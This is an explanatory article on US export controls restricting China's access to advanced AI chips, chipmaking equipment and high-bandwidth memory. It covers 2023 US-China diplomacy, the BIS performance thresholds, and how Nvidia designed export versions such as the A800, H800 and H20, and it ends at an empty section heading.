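# US export controls on China and why the two countries rarely cooperate on AI

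## Technology relations between the United States and China in 2023

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that AI depends on. Later measures extended the restrictions to more chipmaking equipment, to investment and, at times, to AI models. China's government has responded with its own export restrictions. Officials in both countries say that advanced AI could be dangerous, and in November 2023 both governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England supporting international cooperation on its risks, but they have done very little joint work on making AI safe. In 2023 the chip rules were still new, and diplomatic contact between the two governments nearly broke down before partly recovering.

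### Why AI depends on a few chipmakers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes examples. This process, called training, takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for video games, performs thousands of operations in parallel, while an ordinary processor performs only a few. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that GPUs are several orders of magnitude faster at this work than ordinary processors, which means at least hundreds of times faster. Running a finished model for its users takes similar chips.

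The computing used to train AI models has doubled roughly every six months in the era of modern AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain. Growth that fast makes older chips a poor substitute for new ones. The research group Epoch AI found that the H100, a flagship chip released in 2022 by the leading American designer, Nvidia, performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the company's P100 of 2016, even though the H100 cost $34,000 and the P100 $5,700. A developer without access to the newest chips can still train models but needs more chips, more electricity and more time to do the same work.

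No company makes such a chip alone. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the supply chain for a typical Nvidia product. Nvidia designs the chip with specialised software and controls the programming tools that developers use on it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) can then fabricate the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor and keeps it from waiting for data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai assemble the final systems. Factories need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them.

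The shares below come from *Artificial Intelligence*, Epoch AI and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on tracking chips under a future international agreement. The figures are for 2026, but the same firms dominated these steps in 2023.

| Step | Main firms | Home country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use |
| Design software | Three firms | Mainly the United States | 74% between them |
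| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Fabrication of leading-edge AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | All |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |

A Chinese buyer who cannot deal with Nvidia or TSMC has no foreign supplier of the same quality to turn to. American companies make up only part of the chip supply chain, but the rest of it depends on American technology. Nvidia is directly subject to US law. TSMC is not an American company, but it relies on American design software and equipment, and the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. The US government has less direct power over the Dutch toolmaker ASML, and it has had to negotiate with the Netherlands and with Japan, which also makes chipmaking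 tools.

### How US export controls work

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without government permission. AI chips fall under the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. The State Department handles weapons and the Treasury handles sanctions. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the current legal basis to a 2018 law that, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and it can also restrict an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

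To get this permission, an exporter applies to BIS for a licence. BIS has nine days to take a first step, such as granting or refusing the licence or referring the application to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the president. Criminal violations carry maximum penalties of $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to Fergusson and colleagues.

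The outcome of an application depends heavily on the review standard that BIS sets in advance. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. For example, under the October 2022 chip rules, equipment for an advanced plant in China faced a presumption of denial if the plant was Chinese-owned, but case-by-case review if it belonged to a multinational company. BIS has still approved certain exports to firms under a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, last updated in December 2026.

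The Entity List names foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which organisations to list. An organisation need not have broken any export rule to be listed. "Blacklist", a common name for the list, is a little too strong, because the licence requirement varies between entries and Americans may still buy from a listed company. Most sales to a listed company are nevertheless unlikely to be licensed, because the most common standard for reviewing applications is a presumption of denial, as BIS's *Entity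 List FAQs* (2016) explain.

If an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen working in the United States, US law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". Fergusson and colleagues report that Chinese nationals accounted for about 44% of the deemed-export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019. The controls do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, so ordinary scientific exchange between the two countries remains legal.

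### Kinds of cooperation

Whether the two governments cooperate on AI depends a good deal on what the word means. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses it to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means acknowledging shared views, or agreeing on common goals and then pursuing them separately. The paper's example is the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul, which affirmed a shared intent to use AI for good but set up no joint effort. Collaboration means working together towards a shared goal, as when the American and British AI safety institutes ran a joint testing exercise.

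Collaboration such as joint testing takes much more trust than signing a statement, because a government may have to open up its systems, methods or staff to the other side. Enemies can still collaborate. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when American and Soviet teams worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. This served American interests, since an accidental explosion could have started a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

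In official talks, participants speak for their governments and can make commitments. Unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2, bring together scientists, former officials and scholars who do not speak for their governments. They cannot make commitments, but they can discuss ideas that an official could not yet raise, and some of them advise their governments at home. When serving officials join such meetings in a private capacity, as they sometimes do, the talks are called Track 1.5.

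### From the balloon to the November summit

Relations were poor before 2023 began. Beijing had suspended several military channels and its climate talks with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November and agreed to rebuild contact. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to visit Beijing in early February. The trip would have been the first by a US secretary of state in five years, according to USIP's *After Beijing's Balloon, What's Next for U.S.-China Ties?*

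Blinken called off his trip to Beijing on 3 February, hours before departure, because a high-altitude Chinese balloon was drifting over the United States. American officials described it as a surveillance craft. China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had strayed off course. US officials told reporters that Blinken did not want the incident to dominate the talks, according to Ching's *Blinken Postpones China Trip After Balloon Discovered In US Airspace*. An American fighter shot the balloon down the next day, and China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Blinken met China's most senior diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later, but the meeting was tense and the Beijing visit did not take place until June.

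The public tone worsened in March. Xi, who had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public, did so in a speech on 6 March. *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) treated this as unusual. The next day, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned of possible conflict (Michigan Public, *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of potential conflict*, 2023).

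On 27 April, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023) that the United States was protecting its foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies and open trade in the rest. He also borrowed a distinction from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, saying that his government was for "de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". De-risking means reducing dependence only where a rival could exploit it, while decoupling would mean pulling the two economies apart. As examples of dependence, Sullivan said that the United States made only around 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and that China processed more than 80 percent of critical minerals. He added that trade between the two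 countries had set a record the year before.

De-risking had critics in both countries. In a collection of responses compiled by Brookings, the think tank that hosted the speech, Oren Cass of the conservative group American Compass argued that de-risking was insufficient and decoupling was essential. In June, China's premier, Li Qiang, dismissed Western talk of de-risking as a false proposition and said that companies, not governments, were the best judges of risk.

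By then contact had resumed. Sullivan and Wang Yi held two days of talks in Vienna in May, and four senior American officials went to Beijing over the summer. Blinken made his delayed trip in June and saw Xi. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen followed in early July and the climate envoy John Kerry later that month. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the chip controls, went last, at the end of August. She and her Chinese counterpart agreed that their ministries would exchange information about export control enforcement, but she ruled out negotiating over measures her government regarded as matters of national security. While she was in China, news broke that the Chinese company Huawei had a phone with an advanced seven-nanometre processor, a sign of how hard Chinese industry was working to replace foreign chips.

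The United States kept adding controls despite the renewed contact. Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI in August, and BIS tightened its chip rules on 17 October, a month before Biden was due to meet Xi. This time, US officials had briefed Chinese officials on the October rules beforehand, so the rules should not have surprised Beijing. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, judged the rules unlikely to affect the summit. Wang Yi still travelled to Washington in late October, and Biden and Xi met as planned at Woodside, California, on 15 November. Bucknall and colleagues observe that AI did not become a topic for a meeting between the two presidents until 2023.

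### Two accounts of the controls

American officials justify the controls by pointing to what China's armed forces and police could do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the first chip rules, lists advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, autonomous weapons, and the surveillance of China's own citizens. In the officials' view, selling only to civilian customers would not solve the problem, because the Chinese government pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy of turning commercial technology to military use. American inspectors have also had trouble checking where goods end up in China. Sullivan insisted in his April speech that the controls would stay limited to technology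 that could "tilt the military balance", and he rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade".

Chinese leaders see the export controls as an attempt to hold the whole country back. In a March 2023 speech, Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" and blamed them for severe challenges to China's development. In this view, the military rationale for the controls is a pretext for stopping China from catching up.

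Some American evidence supports part of Xi's complaint. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a notice to clients, described the first chip rules as a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed in a speech three weeks earlier. In that speech he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The Congressional Research Service says US policy aims to sustain the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities in fields including defence and intelligence. These goals are wider than keeping chips out of weapons. But record trade is hard to reconcile with all-round suppression, and large parts of the chip industry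 stayed open to Chinese buyers.

The dispute is hard to settle because a processor that can train a chatbot can also train a system for identifying military targets, and nobody can tell from the hardware which it will do. A rule strict enough to keep such chips from China's military will therefore also hold back China's AI companies, whatever the motives of those who wrote it. After the October 2023 update, CSIS described the controls as far stricter and their scope as growing, if only incrementally. This expansion gave Chinese officials a reason to doubt American assurances about the limits of the controls.

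### Technology measures and meetings in 2023

- **January:** BIS extends the October 2022 chip rules to Macau.
- **January:** The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reach an arrangement on chipmaking equipment.
- **3 February:** Blinken postpones his visit to Beijing.
- **2 March:** The United States adds the Chinese server maker Inspur to the Entity List.
- **10–11 May:** Sullivan and Wang Yi meet in Vienna.
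- **21 May:** China bans products of the US memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure.
- **18–19 June:** Blinken visits Beijing.
- **3 July:** China announces export licensing for gallium and germanium.
- **6–9 July:** Yellen visits Beijing.
- **16–19 July:** Kerry visits Beijing.
- **9 August:** Biden signs the order on investment in Chinese technology.
- **27–30 August:** Raimondo visits Beijing and Shanghai.
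- **17 October:** BIS releases its updated chip and equipment rules.
- **1–2 November:** Both governments attend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **15 November:** Biden and Xi meet at Woodside.

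## How the US rules decide which chips China may buy

Since October 2022 BIS has set numerical limits on the performance of chips that exporters may send to China without a licence. Applications to export chips above the limits face a presumption of denial. Exporters can generally send chips below the limits to ordinary Chinese companies without a licence, but they may still need one if the buyer is on the Entity List or plans to use the chips for military purposes. BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips that complied with the first version and were still very useful for training AI.

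### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of 7 October, added an entry for high-performance chips, numbered 3A090, to the US list of controlled goods. The entry covered a chip only if it met two tests. Its processing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

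The rules multiply operations per second by bit length because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, its flagship before the H100, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's data sheet. Multiplying by bit length gives the chip the same score, 4,992, in both cases (312 × 16 and 624 × 8). If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

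The connection test mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others, so slow links leave processors idle. The test covered all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory is volatile, so the speed of a chip's own memory did not count. The test also covered chips "programmable to have" the forbidden speed, so a manufacturer could not avoid it with a speed cap that the customer could remove by changing the software.

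The US evidently based its limits on the A100 chip. The A100's links to other chips run at exactly the 600 GB/s limit, and its processing score is 4% above the limit for processing.

BIS also closed some ways round the entry. Computers and circuit boards containing a listed chip needed a licence too, so Nvidia could not avoid the licence requirement by shipping its processors inside a server. Two new foreign direct product rules, for advanced chips and supercomputers, extended the controls to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A Chinese company that used certain American software to develop a chip above the limits needed a US licence to send the design to a manufacturer abroad. The controls therefore restricted which chips Chinese firms could get manufactured in Taiwan, as well as which they could buy from Nvidia.

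### The A800 and H800

The rule applied only to chips that met both tests, so a company could avoid it by designing a chip that failed either one. Nvidia kept processing power, the main reason customers buy AI chips, unchanged and slowed the connections between chips.

The result was the A800, which Nvidia sold in China in place of the A100. According to Lenovo Press, the computer maker's technical publishing arm, the two chips differ only in the speed of the chip-to-chip link, which is 400 GB/s on the A800 and 600 GB/s on the A100. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 also lists 400 GB/s. Wayne Lam, an analyst quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, called the A800 "a repackaged A100" designed to avoid the restrictions, and thought the decision made good business sense.

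Nvidia then did the same with the H100. The H100 scores 15,832 on the processing test, more than three times the limit, and its links run at 900 GB/s. Nvidia only had to slow the links to make the version for China, the H800, legal to export.

Slower links reduce a chip's value in a large cluster, though engineers can recover some of the loss by having chips exchange data while they calculate, and a chip working alone loses nothing. Within a year, BIS concluded that some chips outside its rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. CSIS identified the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 as the main targets of the revision that followed.

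### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS released the second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explained to its clients, the new version removed connection speed as a criterion and added performance density. It also gave the processing test a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a more exact definition:

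TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations on their data sheets. The A100 can in theory perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as under the first rule.

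BIS needed a new definition because companies had told it that the old one allowed several methods of calculation. Under the 2022 wording, an operation's bit length was that of the longest number going into it or coming out of it. Chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so someone reading the rule literally could have scored the A100 at 624 × 32, or 19,968. The 2023 rule counts only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

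Both rules also don't count sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its data and doubles the speed Nvidia advertises. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the cloud company Spheron notes that this figure assumes sparsity. The rules use half that figure, 1,979 trillion, which multiplied by 8 gives the TPP of 15,832.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip:

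Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. BIS added the density limit because buyers could otherwise get around a per-chip limit by buying more, smaller chips. If a company cut the H100's design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and four of them together could do roughly the work of an H100. Each quarter would still have the H100's density of about 19, because its processing power and area would have shrunk by the same factor. The density limit therefore covers these smaller chips too, as long as each has a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten equal pieces of an H100 would each have a TPP of 1,583 and fall below that minimum, but the buyer would have to connect, house and power ten chips to replace one.

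A manufacturer might also try to lower the density by padding a chip with cheap silicon. The definition of applicable die area makes this difficult because it includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised structures used in more modern processes. Memory and older, flat circuitry add nothing to the area.

### The two tiers of October 2023

The second rule divided data-centre chips into a fully controlled tier and a lower tier for which exporters only had to notify the government.

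| Tier | A chip belongs here if | To export it to China, the seller must |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more | Obtain a licence, under a presumption of denial |
| Notification | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more, and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer |

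A chip that meets a condition in both rows belongs in the fully controlled tier. The density limit of 5.92 is again just below the A100's density of 6.04.

The notification tier works as a licence exception, a standing permission to export without a licence if the seller meets certain conditions. The seller needs a written purchase order and may not supply a military user. BIS and the other export control departments then have 25 calendar days to review the seller's notice. If they don't object, the seller receives a confirmation number and can ship, and needs no further notice for later shipments under the same order. If they object, the seller can only apply for an ordinary licence, which carries a presumption of denial. This arrangement, which CSIS described as a "gray zone", lets officials decide case by case on chips that a well-funded developer could use to train large models, without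 committing to a general ban.

The rules are looser for chips made for personal computers and other consumer products. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, and otherwise qualifies for the notification procedure. This leaves most gaming cards uncontrolled, though the exemption does not physically prevent a buyer from using them in a data centre. BIS asked the public how it might distinguish consumer chips from data-centre chips more precisely.

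### Five Nvidia chips under the two rules

The table applies both rules, as BIS first wrote them, to the version of each Nvidia chip with the fastest processing. The A100's die area of 826 square millimetres comes from Nvidia's technical description, and the H100's 814 comes from the hardware site Wccftech. The H800 has the same processing figures as the H100 because Nvidia slowed its links but not its AI arithmetic. Performance figures for the H20, a later design for China, come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Its die area is based on the assumption that it uses the same die as the H100.

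| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | Licence | Full control |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | No licence | Full control |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 900 | Licence | Full control |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | Below 600 | No licence | Full control |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 (assumed) | 2.91 | 900 | No licence | Neither tier |

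Under the first rule, the A800 and H800 were legal only because their link speeds were lower than those of their parent chips, the A100 and H100. The second rule did not include link speed as a criterion, so all four chips fell into the fully controlled tier.

### The H20 and designing to a threshold

The exporter did not have to notify BIS about the H20, because the chip fell below both thresholds of the notification tier. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 148 trillion at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368 either way. That is 1.3% below 2,400, where the tier begins for a chip of this density. A chip with the H20's TPP also enters the tier if its density reaches 3.2, but the H20 stays below that as long as its applicable die area is more than 740 square millimetres. If it uses the H100's die, its density is about 9% below that limit.

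In designing the A800, H800 and H20, Nvidia reduced what the rule in force at the time measured and kept or improved the rest. The A800 and H800 kept their full processing power but had slower links. The H20 has much less processing power than the H100, but its links are as fast because the new rule no longer restricted link speed. Its memory is also larger than the H100's (96 gigabytes against 80) and faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35).

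The second rule still reduced the processing power of the chips that China could buy. The H800 matched the H100's processing power, whereas the H20 has 15% of it. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100, and they would take up more space and use more electricity. The density limit also raised Nvidia's costs, because a chip with the H20's processing power needs a large die to stay out of the notification tier. A designer could exceed a TPP of 2,400 without having to give notice only by keeping the density under 1.6, which would take more than 1,500 square millimetres of modern silicon, nearly twice the area of the H100's die.

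A company that designs a product just inside a legal limit is obeying the law, and a limit that nobody approached would probably be too loose or too strict to matter. The limit needs to measure what makes the chip useful. Link speed was a poor choice on its own, since Nvidia could reduce it and still sell a powerful training chip. Processing power is a better measure for training, but it works less well for running a finished model, where fast memory like the H20's also matters.

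### The case against fixed thresholds

A language model produces text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. At the speeds given above, an H20 can read the whole model about 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times. With a single user, reading the parameters takes longer than the arithmetic, so the H20 could be a fifth faster than the H100, even though the H100 has almost seven times its processing power.

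The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them for many users' requests, but each request adds arithmetic. For the same model, and at the chips' theoretical peak speeds, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. Longer conversations raise that number, because the chip must also read a record of each conversation from memory. The H20 is therefore strong for some ways of running models and weak for others, a difference its TPP of 2,368 does not reflect.

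Leaving out memory speed is defensible if the controls are meant to limit training, which was BIS's main focus in the 2023 rule. It wanted to cover chips that could train advanced models with military applications. But the controls were also meant to limit what China's armed forces and police could do with AI, and they use it by running finished models. Training and running a model are also less separate than the rules imply, since in reinforcement learning the model is run many times to produce attempts at a task and learns from the scores they receive.

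A wider objection is that manufacturers can design chips to fit any published numerical limit, so BIS will always be correcting its last rule. Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800 and to the second with the H20, which TweakTown expected to enter mass production in the second quarter of 2024, about half a year after the rule came out.

The main argument for fixed numbers is that people can apply them. BIS assumes the highest performance that a manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so an exporter can work out a chip's status from published figures, and an official can check the answer without a laboratory. A manufacturer that understated the figures to escape the controls would be telling customers that its chip is slower than it is. A rule against chips "useful for advanced AI" would be harder to design around, but exporters would face criminal penalties under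 a standard that nobody could state in advance. Companies already found the first rule too hard to apply. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate trade to be safe. BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculation, and Baker McKenzie named the new formula's "clear, objective criteria" as one of the most important changes.

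The numbers in the rules can also change, and CSIS reported in 2023 that the US government expected to update the rules every year. But Chinese companies can stock up before a revision takes effect. BIS recognized a similar risk when asked why it had not given companies more time before the first rule took effect. It answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. The second rule came a year after the first, and Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and H800s for much of that year.

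These replies are persuasive about fixed numbers in general, but they do not explain why the rule had no limit on memory speed. Memory speed is also on the data sheet, so BIS could have set a limit as clear as the one for processing power. Another limit would have caught more chips with ordinary commercial uses, but the rule would have been no harder to enforce. BIS later put separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, and the government restricted the H20, then licensed sales of it and of the more powerful H200.

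### Chinese companies outside China

The first rule covered exports to China and Macau, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country could often buy restricted chips without a licence. By 2023 BIS had found reports of Chinese companies buying these chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad that contained them.

The October 2023 rule dealt with this in two ways. First, it expanded the list of destinations that require a licence for advanced chips. The expanded list includes countries that the United States lists because of national security concerns, missile technology or an arms embargo, except those also on its lists of closer partners. CSIS counted 43 additional countries. It cited Kyrgyzstan as an example of the risk, because the country had little history of trading in chips and its chip trade had suddenly grown. For most of the added countries, BIS adopted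 a presumption of approval, meaning that it would normally grant the licence. The requirement there mainly lets officials see who is buying before the chips leave.

BIS then added a restriction often called the headquarters rule. An exporter needs a licence to send an advanced chip to a company anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the company, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, a German company could buy H100s for a data centre in Germany without a licence, but a Chinese cloud provider would need one to do the same. In the newly added countries, a buyer with a Chinese parent faces a presumption of denial, while a local company gets a presumption of approval. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers in other countries and continuing to train their models there.

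The headquarters rule, which BIS restated in 2026, depends on the exporter knowing who owns the buyer, but a buyer can hide its parent behind other companies. The rule also depends on who receives the chips rather than who uses them, and a Chinese developer that rents computing time from an American or Malaysian cloud company never receives any. BIS had noticed this problem by October 2023, when it asked cloud providers whether it should require them to identify their customers.

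## Controls on chipmaking equipment, investment, companies and AI models

Most of the remaining US restrictions make it harder for China to produce the advanced chips it cannot buy, by limiting its access to chipmaking machines, fast memory, American engineers and American capital. The Entity List applies to named organisations. Since 2025, the US government has also tried twice to control AI models themselves.

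### Chipmaking equipment

The October 2022 rule restricted equipment mainly according to its destination. An exporter needed a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, even a spare part, to a factory in China if the exporter knew that the factory made any of these:

- processors with non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, half the distance between repeated lines, of 18 nanometres or less
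- flash storage with 128 or more layers

A factory making older chips could still buy most of the same machines, and an exporter cannot easily see what happens to them after delivery. A covered bridge, for example, can carry silicon wafers from an unrestricted plant to a restricted one next door. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat such a connection as a warning sign. It had already begun to rely less on buyers' assurances in October 2023, when it added many machines to the control list by their technical characteristics. Exporters need a licence to send those machines to any factory in China.

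American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of this equipment, but if they alone had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought from the Netherlands' ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron. After the American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached their arrangement in January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands introduced export licence requirements that do not name China. Japan's took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch requirements followed on 1 September and covered ASML's newer lithography machines and some tools for depositing thin layers of material.

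In the months in between, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to the company's results. ASML attributed much of the rise to earlier orders that it could finally fill, mostly for factories making older kinds of chips.

Advanced machines also need experts to install and repair them. Since 12 October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, including by shipping or servicing equipment, even if the goods have no American content. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the restriction now applies mainly to those employed by Chinese firms. Dutch or Taiwanese engineers can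 still do the same work without breaching this rule.

In December 2024 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover toolmakers in countries without matching controls. Certain foreign-made machines now need a US licence for export to China if they contain a chip made with American technology, and almost all modern machines do. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan. ASML's sales to China from the Netherlands therefore depend mainly on the Dutch government's decisions.

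A restricted customer can get round the controls on chips made at TSMC by ordering through another firm. In 2024 investigators took apart a processor from Huawei, which was on the Entity List, and found silicon made by TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that any advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome this presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client notice *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

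### Why lithography is the hardest step to replace

Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a wafer with light. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

Smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and pass it through water to reach an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

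| ASML machine | Limit in one exposure | Controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | About 10 nm | The Netherlands declined to renew an export licence in 2019 |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | About 36 nm | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | About 36 nm | US licence for advanced factories since November 2023; Dutch licence since September 2024 |

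A factory can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting them over several exposures, and Huawei's supplier SMIC made the seven-nanometre processor of 2023 this way. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, or the chip fails. The controls therefore separate newer from older DUV machines by overlay, which is how precisely a machine aligns one layer with another. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, and the US rule of October 2023 raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres for equipment going to advanced factories.

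EUV machines are hard to copy because air and glass absorb the light they use, so the whole process has to take place in a vacuum, with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not begin large-scale production with EUV until around 2019, even though ASML could draw on the best suppliers in Europe, the United States and Japan. Chinese companies already sell machines for other chipmaking steps, such as etching. The biggest gap in the lithography controls is the large number of DUV machines that Chinese factories bought before the rules took effect and can keep using.

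### High-bandwidth memory

A Chinese company that makes a good processor still needs fast memory. In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from processors. A memory stack needs a licence for export to China if its memory bandwidth density is greater than 2. This density is the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres.

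An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, can transfer 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, a bandwidth density of about 7.4. Ordinary graphics memory has a density of around 0.4, well below the limit. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It allowed an exception for some stacks with a density below 3.3, under conditions intended to keep track of them. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

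The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because the chip rules apply to the finished product. Chinese companies could therefore get HBM by buying H20 chips until the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. They could also stockpile HBM before the memory rule took effect. The rule does not stop Chinese manufacturers from developing their own HBM.

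### Investment in Chinese technology companies

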